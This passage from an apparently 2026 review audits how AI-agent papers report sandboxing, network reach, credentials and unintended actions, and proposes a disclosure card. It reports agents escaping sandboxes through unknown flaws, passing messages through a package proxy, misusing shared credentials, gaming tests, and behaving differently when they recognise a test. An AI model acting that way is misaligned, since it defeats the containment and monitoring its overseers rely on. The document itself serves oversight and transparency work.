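"Stated" means that the paper answers the question for its main experiments, even if the answer is unflattering. "Partly" means that the paper covers only some of the system, names a control without giving its setting, or describes misbehaviour without counting it. "Absent" means that the paper's description of the environment leaves the question open, even if the released code answers it. The column on reach covers only the network because so few papers list the files an agent could open.

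| Work | Year | Where actions run | What they can reach | What enforces the limit | Was it tested | Credentials | Unintended actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2021 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| MBPP | 2021 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| WebGPT | 2021 | Partly | Stated | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| PAL | 2022 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
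| AgentBench | 2023 | Stated | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| WebArena | 2023 | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Stated | Absent |
| The AI Scientist | 2024 | Partly | Partly | Stated | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ROME | 2025 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| ExploitGym | 2026 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent | Absent | Partly |
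| Amazon's Sandman | 2026 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent | Absent |
| OpenAI on the July incident | 2026 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Partly | Stated | Stated |

A second reader could reasonably move several of these marks by one step. The AI Scientist gets "stated" for enforcement because its developers admitted that there was hardly any enforcement. MBPP's only credit is for reporting a few programs that gamed its tests, which harmed nothing outside the tests.

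Such a change would not fill the column on testing. Only Amazon's engineers, among those in the table, describe trying to do what their sandbox was meant to prevent. OpenAI is marked "partly" because it didn't describe its test. Credentials are reported almost as rarely. Only WebArena and OpenAI describe them, and OpenAI did so after agents had misused a credential.

### Steady improvement

If "stated" counts as one point and "partly" as half a point, the three works from 2021 average 2.0 out of 6, the six from 2022 to 2025 average 1.5, and the three from 2026 average 4.3. The averages stayed roughly flat through 2025 and then jumped, which doesn't fit steady improvement very well.

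The jump also depends on the choice of works. The three from 2026 are a hacking benchmark, a paper about sandboxes and an account of an escape, all of which would be hard to write without discussing sandboxes or network access. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, also from 2026, gives no network rule for SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench. If the table had three system cards instead of those works, it might show no jump.

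Some less specialised papers from 2026 describe their environments well. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which compares harnesses, describes network access in one sentence: "the agent can reach the model and nothing else on the network." In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), agents run shell commands on a shared host. The researchers gave each agent a fresh folder without the answers or the grading code. They call this "task-level content isolation" and explain that it is not a security sandbox, although many earlier authors would have called it one.

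*RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce machine learning papers, lists the folders that the agent's container could read or change. The grader relies on one of these folders, which holds the harness's logs. The authors acknowledge that an agent could rewrite those logs without any check detecting it.

These papers show that a useful disclosure can be short, and that authors can admit a weakness and still publish. They can't show how common such disclosures are, because a search for papers about sandboxes will miss the ones that don't describe a sandbox.

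### Decline after 2021

The Codex paper reported isolation better than any other paper of 2021. The papers on MBPP, APPS and AlphaCode, from about the same time, did not mention it. The difference between the Codex and PAL papers is therefore weak evidence that standards collapsed within a year, since almost any later paper would look worse than the Codex paper.

Comparing similar publications also suggests that reporting has not improved. The Codex paper and the Kimi K2 report both introduce a model that writes code. OpenAI described its sandbox in three paragraphs in 2021, while Moonshot AI described its sandboxes in two sentences in 2025, when models could do much more.

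OpenAI's "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", which introduced Codex, explained why ordinary containers were not safe enough and what OpenAI used instead. Three years later, Chan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, named the container software for MLE-bench but wrote that their infrastructure "does not rely on" the container or the virtual machine for security. They rely on the wider cluster but describe it only as "designed to be robust", which tells readers almost nothing about how it provides that security.

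The MLE-bench paper reports more about what the agents did. It describes an automated check of the logs from medal-winning attempts, which looked for agents trying to get data or code by unauthorised means. People reviewed every case it flagged and judged them all to be false alarms. The Codex paper has no comparable check, so this kind of disclosure improved between the two papers, although another kind got worse.

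Two pairs of papers are too few to establish a general decline. The descriptions may also have become shorter simply because running model-written code was new enough in 2021 to need explaining but was routine by 2024.

### Better repeatability, with little change in containment

The record up to 2025 fits this reading best. Between 2023 and 2024, benchmark developers adopted containers mainly to make scores repeatable, while the three right-hand columns of the table stayed almost empty. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) continues the work on repeatability by releasing the environment images, tests and reference solutions for every task, so that outsiders can rerun any of them.

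A paper can explain one purpose of its sandbox and leave another unexplained. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can replicate social science studies, says in a single sentence that its sandbox "serves as a safety measure" and makes the results reproducible. The paper explains that the sandbox makes results reproducible by recording the exact environment and commands, but doesn't explain how it provides safety.

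The audit itself is mild evidence for this reading. The two researchers' list of what a reader needs to know about an agent's run includes a fingerprint of the container but not whether it had internet access.

Repeatability has improved less than the spread of Docker suggests, since none of the eight agent benchmarks in the audit published a digest. By 2026 some authors were reporting on containment in detail, but mostly where containment was the subject of the paper or had already failed, so the evidence shows better disclosure only in those cases.

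### Early and late papers are not like for like

All three readings compare publications that differ in authorship and purpose as well as date. In 2021, most of the relevant papers came from company researchers introducing a model or a set of programming problems. Later papers came from university groups building benchmarks, engineers describing infrastructure and companies explaining an incident. An incident report has to cover unintended actions, because they are the reason for writing it. A benchmark paper has limited space, and its reviewers are more likely to ask about baselines than about network access.

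The risks changed even more. PAL's programs were mostly short calculations, so readers lose little by not knowing which computer ran them. Kimi K2 is a far more capable model, and its training used sandboxes on a far larger scale. Both papers are marked "absent" in the network column, but Kimi K2's omission leaves out much more of what readers need to judge the danger.

Holding every paper to the same standard works for tracking authors' habits, but the standard for adequate disclosure has to rise with what the agents can do. The WebGPT paper argued the same in 2021 about the burden of proving that web access is safe. By this rising standard, papers from 2025 that reported only as much as those from 2021 had fallen behind.

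## What a disclosure standard should require

Researchers, governments and companies have written forms, checklists and rules for testing AI agents. Most help people compare scores or run tests safely, and few cover what a paper should report about its sandbox. Much of this material is still useful for a disclosure standard.

### The harness card and the evidence behind it

Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often affects a score more than the model does. They tested three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal harness gave the model its whole history and raw error messages. The middle one compressed the history and retried failed tool calls. The full one also made the model check its own work and could return a run to an earlier state after an error.

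| Tasks solved | Minimal harness | Middle harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model ranked first under one of the harnesses. To compare the effects of harness and model, Zhang and colleagues calculated the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of each row and each column. The variance averaged 18.48 for rows, where only the harness changes, and 2.37 for columns, where only the model changes, a ratio of 7.8.

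The design favours a high ratio because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and harnesses that differed a lot. They limit their argument to models of similar ability and don't claim that the ratio holds elsewhere. They also count six of nine comparisons in which two models swapped places when the harness changed. Two of the six depend on Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 under the middle harness, a difference of one attempt out of 200.

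Public results also suggest that a model's score depends on its harness. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. The six leading models were 4.9 points apart with the standard harness. Readers therefore can't safely rank models this close together without knowing which harness each one used.

All nine combinations in the experiment used the same Docker environment, so the results are not evidence about network access. The case for reporting the network policy rests on other work, such as Scale AI's test with Hugging Face blocked and CAISI's review of its own logs.

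Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark result come with a "Harness Card", a form with seven groups of fields. The execution group includes sandboxing, file access, network access and time limits. The governance group includes allowlists, the handling of secrets and the points where a person must approve an action. The card covers the first three of the six questions and the one on credentials. Authors also report which logs they kept, but the card has no field for unintended actions or for a test of the sandbox.

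Neither of the paper's two completed examples for the experiment gives the network policy. The short one's execution entry reads "Docker SWE-bench runner; 50 steps; 120s step timeout". The long one has 25 rows and even gives the number of earlier states the harness keeps, but it has no row for the network, file access or secrets. Its governance row describes two of the harnesses as having a "permissive permission model". A reader can't tell whether the agents could look up the published fixes.

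This is probably an oversight. A shared network setting could have raised all nine scores, but it was easy to forget because it can't by itself explain why scores differed between harnesses. Yet Zhang and colleagues write that omitting any of the card's fields makes it harder to separate the effects of the model and the harness. If the people who designed the form can enter only "Docker", other authors will too. A standard should therefore give the network its own field and not accept the name of a piece of software as the answer.

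### Checklists and official guidance

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to attach a checklist to every paper. The 2025 version had 16 questions, including one on computing resources, such as memory and running time, and one on safeguards for releasing models or data that people could misuse. An author could answer all 16 properly without mentioning where a model's code ran or what it could contact.

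The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu et al., 2025) is for people who build benchmarks. They use it to check, among other things, that agents can't access the answers and that leftovers from one task don't affect the next. A careful check should have found the later fixes in SWE-bench's copies of projects. But the checklist covers the benchmark as released, and whoever runs the benchmark often sets the network policy.

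In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft has separate sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, left tests of agents out of its own best-practice guide. It listed sandbox configuration among the extra complications of such tests and referred readers to the NIST draft and other documents.

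After the summer's incidents, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which recommends a strict allowlist where possible and a monitored gateway for any necessary traffic. It also advises operators to limit communication between agents to intended channels, test their controls before relying on them, and verify containment before resuming work after an incident. In July, OpenAI's agents were online again within a day of the restart, which supports the advice to verify containment first. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests, but it is voluntary.

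The last of its ten practices is "Share Information Publicly," but its definitions may be more useful to authors. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits, whether or not they affect an outsider. A "near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Without shared definitions, one author might report only a break-in while another reports every blocked connection. The agencies exclude actions that an attacker caused, for instance by planting instructions on a web page, so authors who adopt the definitions should report such actions separately.

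Australia's cyber security agency published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026 for organisations that test agents' hacking abilities or prepare agents for cyber defence. The guidance recommends short-lived credentials and tests of the emergency shutdown, and it cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Its definition of "harness" includes the monitoring, controls and infrastructure around a test as well as the software that passes on tool calls. An author who writes "we disclose our harness" could therefore mean that software alone or the whole setup, which is another reason to report each setting under its own heading.

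### Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators

On 31 August Anthropic wrote that it had asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Under these practices, by default, the sandbox can contact only the model's interface, and the keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox. The evaluator must verify this configuration before every evaluation.

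The evaluator should also have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. This test needs close human supervision, a sandbox with no internet access and, ideally, a second sandbox around the first. The evaluator should tell the model to stop and report if it gets out. The evaluator should also confirm that each task is solvable, because an agent that can't complete a task will often look for another way. During the evaluation, a monitor that knows the permitted scope should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that exceeds that scope.

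Anthropic also wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). If the machine turns out to be online, the statement of fact is false, but the instruction still makes sense.

These rules respond closely to what went wrong in the summer. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes similar changes, including tighter internet controls and live monitoring, that UK AISI made to its own tests before resuming most of them.

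Anthropic's rules do not require publication, so an evaluator could follow all of them and still write only "we tested the model in a sandbox". But the evaluator would already have most of the facts a reader needs, including when somebody last verified the configuration, so publishing a summary would add little work.

### What the law requires

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to make their evaluations rigorous and reproducible. They describe those evaluations in a report to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They also report serious incidents to the Office, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

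California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Most categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, though the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If an agent escaped a sandbox and broke into a company's servers without hurting anyone, its developer might not have to report it.

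Both sets of rules give officials information that the public may never see, and neither requires a developer to publish the network policy used when measuring a benchmark score.

### Fields for every paper, and more for riskier work

The six questions can serve as a disclosure form if each has a minimum answer. A study of short maths programs doesn't need the same detail as a test of hacking, so some fields should apply only to higher-risk work. Work should count as higher-risk if any of these is true:

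- The researchers have reduced or removed the model's safeguards.
- The task involves hacking, escaping or avoiding oversight.
- The agent holds real accounts or money, or can change anything outside the researchers' own systems.
- The researchers are training a model that uses tools, over more than 100,000 runs.

The last number is a judgement. If an action has a one in 100,000 chance of happening in each run, it has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 100,000 independent runs.

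| Question | Every paper | Higher-risk work adds | A failure behind the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do actions run? | The environment for each tool, the kernel boundary, software versions and image digests | Who operates the machines, and what separates agents from one another | SWE-bench's official harness covers only the test of the finished patch |
| What can be reached? | The network policy in each phase, including proxies and stored web pages; any answers in the sandbox | Neighbouring services, shared storage and other agents | OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a package proxy |
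| What enforces the limit? | A prompt, the harness, a rule inside the sandbox or a barrier outside it | What the prompt says about the network, and who or what can stop a run | Anthropic's prompts ruled out internet access on machines that had it |
| Was the limit tested? | The date, method, coverage and result of a connection test, or "not tested" | Attempts to escape, and new tests after each change | Six of Amazon's "offline" sandboxes reached the internet |
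| What credentials does the agent hold? | "None", or the kind of account and what it permits | Whether runs share credentials, and how quickly staff can revoke them | OpenAI's workloads shared a credential for the package proxy |
| What unintended actions were seen? | Whether anyone reviewed the logs, how, and what they found | Counts of incidents and near-misses, with the number of runs | DeepSeek described misbehaviour without counts |

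Every paper should fill in the network field, because network access can change a score even if the agent does no harm. The field has to cover each phase because an agent may use access that researchers opened for another purpose, as o3 did in the CAISI tests that Hamin and Edelman describe.

"Unknown" and "not tested" should be acceptable answers in an ordinary paper. They are unflattering, but more useful to a reader than no answer. If reviewers treated them as grounds for rejection, authors would have a reason to guess.

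How logs are reviewed for unintended actions matters as much as what the review finds. Authors could report "none" whether two people read every log or nobody read any. Many groups will use a language model to screen logs, and its instructions affect what it finds. Hamin and Edelman found that reviewing models did best with concrete examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Authors who use a model to review logs should publish its instructions with the results.

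### How to report an isolation test

A disclosure standard should require a date for each sandbox test, because the environment may change afterwards. OpenAI gave neither a date nor a method for its test of the July sandbox, so readers can't tell whether the test came before or after the company rebuilt its package proxy, or whether it included the proxy.

Researchers can report sandbox tests in an ordinary paper, as *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) does. Its 51 small Python tests check what untrusted code can do in a sandbox. Nineteen try to gather information about the system and its files, and 17 concern changing files and permissions. Eight try to communicate with the outside world, for example by loading a web page or sending an email. The last seven concern damage, such as filling the disk or shutting down the machine.

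The researchers ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in containers under gVisor and blocks almost all network traffic. They reported each result as "accessed", "denied" or "unknown". Dyff blocked all eight kinds of outside communication. On a research laptop, the attempts to communicate with the outside and to restart or shut down the machine succeeded.

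The laptop results also show that the communication tests work. If a script reports that it could not contact a website, the firewall may have stopped it, or the script may be broken. Running the same script on a machine known to be online helps show which explanation is right, and authors should report that check too.

Dyff's developers publish its configuration with its source code, and they had clearly thought about isolation. The tests still found that code in the container could read environment variables, including keys and network addresses. This led to a review of whether the container needed them. A reader of the configuration might have missed these variables, which bear directly on the question about credentials.

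Rabin and colleagues say they inferred some results. To avoid causing damage, they often checked whether code had permission to change a file instead of changing it, and they inferred from a blocked network that a flood of web requests would also fail. The labels can also omit detail. Dyff's result for using up computing resources is "denied", although code there may run heavy calculations for long periods within a fixed limit. Authors should therefore publish the result and method for each test, rather than only a sentence such as "our sandbox passed SandboxEval".

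The suite also has gaps that matter for the incidents of 2026. Its communication tests try to reach public services, so they don't show what code can do through a permitted package proxy or an open internal address. Rabin and colleagues acknowledge that their 51 tests can't cover every kind of attack.

For most papers, a much smaller test would be enough. Before the first run, a script inside each kind of sandbox could try to load a public website, contact an address not on the allowlist, and open the folder that holds the answers. If several agents run at once, the script could also write a file from one sandbox and look for it from another. It should run on every machine or image if possible, because a wrong setting may affect only a few of them.

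### A completed card

Suppose a university group tests a coding agent five times on each of 200 bugs from public software projects, for 1,000 runs in total. The one-line description on the left is typical of real papers.

| Question | "We ran all experiments in sandboxed Docker containers." | Completed card |
|---|---|---|
| Where do actions run? | In Docker; the statement may or may not cover every tool | The agent's shell and file editor run in a Docker container under gVisor, with a new container for each attempt. Hidden tests run in a separate container. The repository gives the gVisor version and 200 image digests, one for each bug. |
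| What can be reached? | Unknown | While the agent works: only a package proxy, which serves releases older than the bug's fix. During the hidden tests: nothing. The agent's container holds no later project history, hidden tests or reference solutions. |
| What enforces the limit? | Unknown | A firewall on the host, outside the containers. The prompt also tells the agent not to look for the published fix. |
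| Was the limit tested? | Unknown | Yes, on 14 September 2026, before the first run. A script in all 200 images tried two public websites, one numerical address and the hidden-test container. Three images reached a website because of an old network setting. The group corrected them and repeated the test on all 200 the next day, and every attempt failed. The same script reached both websites from an unrestricted laptop. Nobody tried to escape from gVisor. |
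| What credentials does the agent hold? | Unknown | None. The harness holds the key for the model provider and runs outside the containers. |
| What unintended actions were seen? | Unknown | The group kept full logs of all 1,000 runs. A language model screened every log, and two people read the 38 that it flagged and a random 50 of the rest. Six runs tried to download a later release of the project, and the proxy refused each time. Two runs deleted test files in their own containers. |

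The card would fit in an appendix, and the main text would need only a sentence or two: "Agents ran in gVisor containers that could connect only to a package proxy. A test of all 200 images on 15 September found no other connection."

Readers can use the details to work out how much the downloads could have changed the score. Six runs are 0.6% of the total, so the score would have risen by at most 0.6 points if every download had succeeded and turned a failure into a pass. Another group could also download the images, repeat the connection test and look for answers that the first group missed.

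The card also discloses that three images had been online and that nobody had tested gVisor itself, which the authors might have preferred to omit. Neither is a reason to distrust the study. Finding the online images shows that the test could detect a fault, and knowing that gVisor was untested lets readers see how far the evidence for isolation goes.

### Could the details help attackers or warn models?

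The network policy is of little use to an attacker, but a software version is more sensitive because an attacker can look up its known flaws. This hardly matters for a finished study, since the containers usually no longer exist when the paper appears. A company that runs the same platform every day has a better reason to withhold the version until it has upgraded.

Later models could also train on papers that include a test network's hostnames, the full prompt or the contents of planted files, and then recognise the test when they are given it. This is a serious objection to disclosure, particularly for safety tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, as newer Claude models may have done in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident.

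Researchers can reduce this risk by leaving such identifying details, which the fields don't require, out of the public card while the environment remains in use. For the prompt, they need only report whether it contained a ban on internet access or a claim that there was none.

### The burden on small groups

Agent research can be cheap. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues involved 1,800 runs and cost about $216 in model fees. Following Anthropic's rules, which include a second sandbox, supervised escape attempts and live monitoring, could easily cost more. A standard that demanded the same from everyone would push small groups out of the field or encourage them to fill in the form carelessly.

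The fields required of every paper take much less work to fill in. Most record a choice the researchers have already made, and a connection test needs only a short script. Reading logs takes longer, so "not reviewed" is an acceptable answer for an ordinary paper.

Harness developers could do much of the remaining work. A harness could run the connection test automatically, as Amazon's system does before grading, then save the result and fill in the software versions and digests. If one team added this to a popular harness, hundreds of others would not have to write their own scripts. A card the harness generates from the running environment is also less likely to contain a mistake than one an author fills in from memory.

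### A completed form can be wrong

A form that relies on authors' beliefs would have repeated Anthropic's mistake about its partner's machines and perhaps made it more convincing.

The isolation test field helps here because it requires a date and a method. To fill it in, someone at Anthropic or Irregular would have had to find out when anyone last tried an outside connection from those machines. They could then have run the test or written "not tested", either of which would have been better than a confident "offline". An author could still invent a test, but the known failures involved honest people who hadn't checked.

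Even a real test may miss a route. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws, and the sandbox they escaped would have passed a simple connection test. A successful test is therefore evidence only about the routes someone tried. When authors learn of another route, they should correct the card and date the correction, as OpenAI did with its July announcement.

### Public, restricted and delayed disclosure

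The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI developers, warns against confusing different channels for information about AI risks. It describes information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, usually before anything has gone wrong. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides for a May workshop, defines incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated government body. A company could do both conscientiously and still tell readers of its papers nothing about its sandboxes.

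The fields required of every paper should be public from the start. Readers need them to interpret the score, and they reveal little that anyone could misuse. Most of the extra fields required for higher-risk work can also be made public in general terms.

Exact firewall rules, unrepaired flaws and logs that identify victims are better shown only to a government body or an outside evaluator. The value of this restricted disclosure depends on what the outsiders may examine and publish. OpenAI, for example, chose the period that METR could study. A public card should therefore name whoever saw the restricted material and describe what they could check.

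Delaying disclosure works well for flaws that someone can repair. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days before they publish a flaw, and AI developers could use a similar limit for details of a sandbox escape. The date has to be fixed in advance, or a temporary delay can become permanent. It makes less sense to delay reporting that agents had internet access when the developer believed they did not, because other groups may have the same fault in tests that are still running.

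### Who could enforce a standard

Conferences could add disclosure requirements quickly. NeurIPS, for example, already rejects papers that lack its checklist, so its organisers could add a question about network access and isolation tests for any paper in which a model uses tools. Reviewers rarely have time to run anything, so they would mostly check that an answer exists, but even that would lead many papers to report what they now omit. Some conferences also have volunteers who try out authors' code, and they could repeat the connection test.

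Leaderboard operators have more control over individual scores. They can reject an entry without a card, or rank agents with open internet access separately from those without it. They first need a rule for each benchmark on what agents may use, as Hamin and Edelman recommend. They can also require entrants to publish their agents' logs, so that outsiders can check the card against the logs.

Conferences and leaderboards have little influence over work that a company never submits to them. That includes most training runs and tests of unreleased models, such as the OpenAI prototype that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Only regulators can require disclosure of this work. They could ask large developers for the higher-risk fields regularly, whether or not an incident has occurred, and publish a version without the sensitive details.

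If a company is punished mainly for the incidents it reports, it has a reason not to search its logs thoroughly. A regulator could instead impose heavier penalties for failing to test a sandbox, keep logs or report what they contain. American aviation has a partial precedent. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA get limited protection from penalties. A similar arrangement for AI developers would probably bring in more reports of near-misses, such as an agent probing its sandbox and failing to get out.
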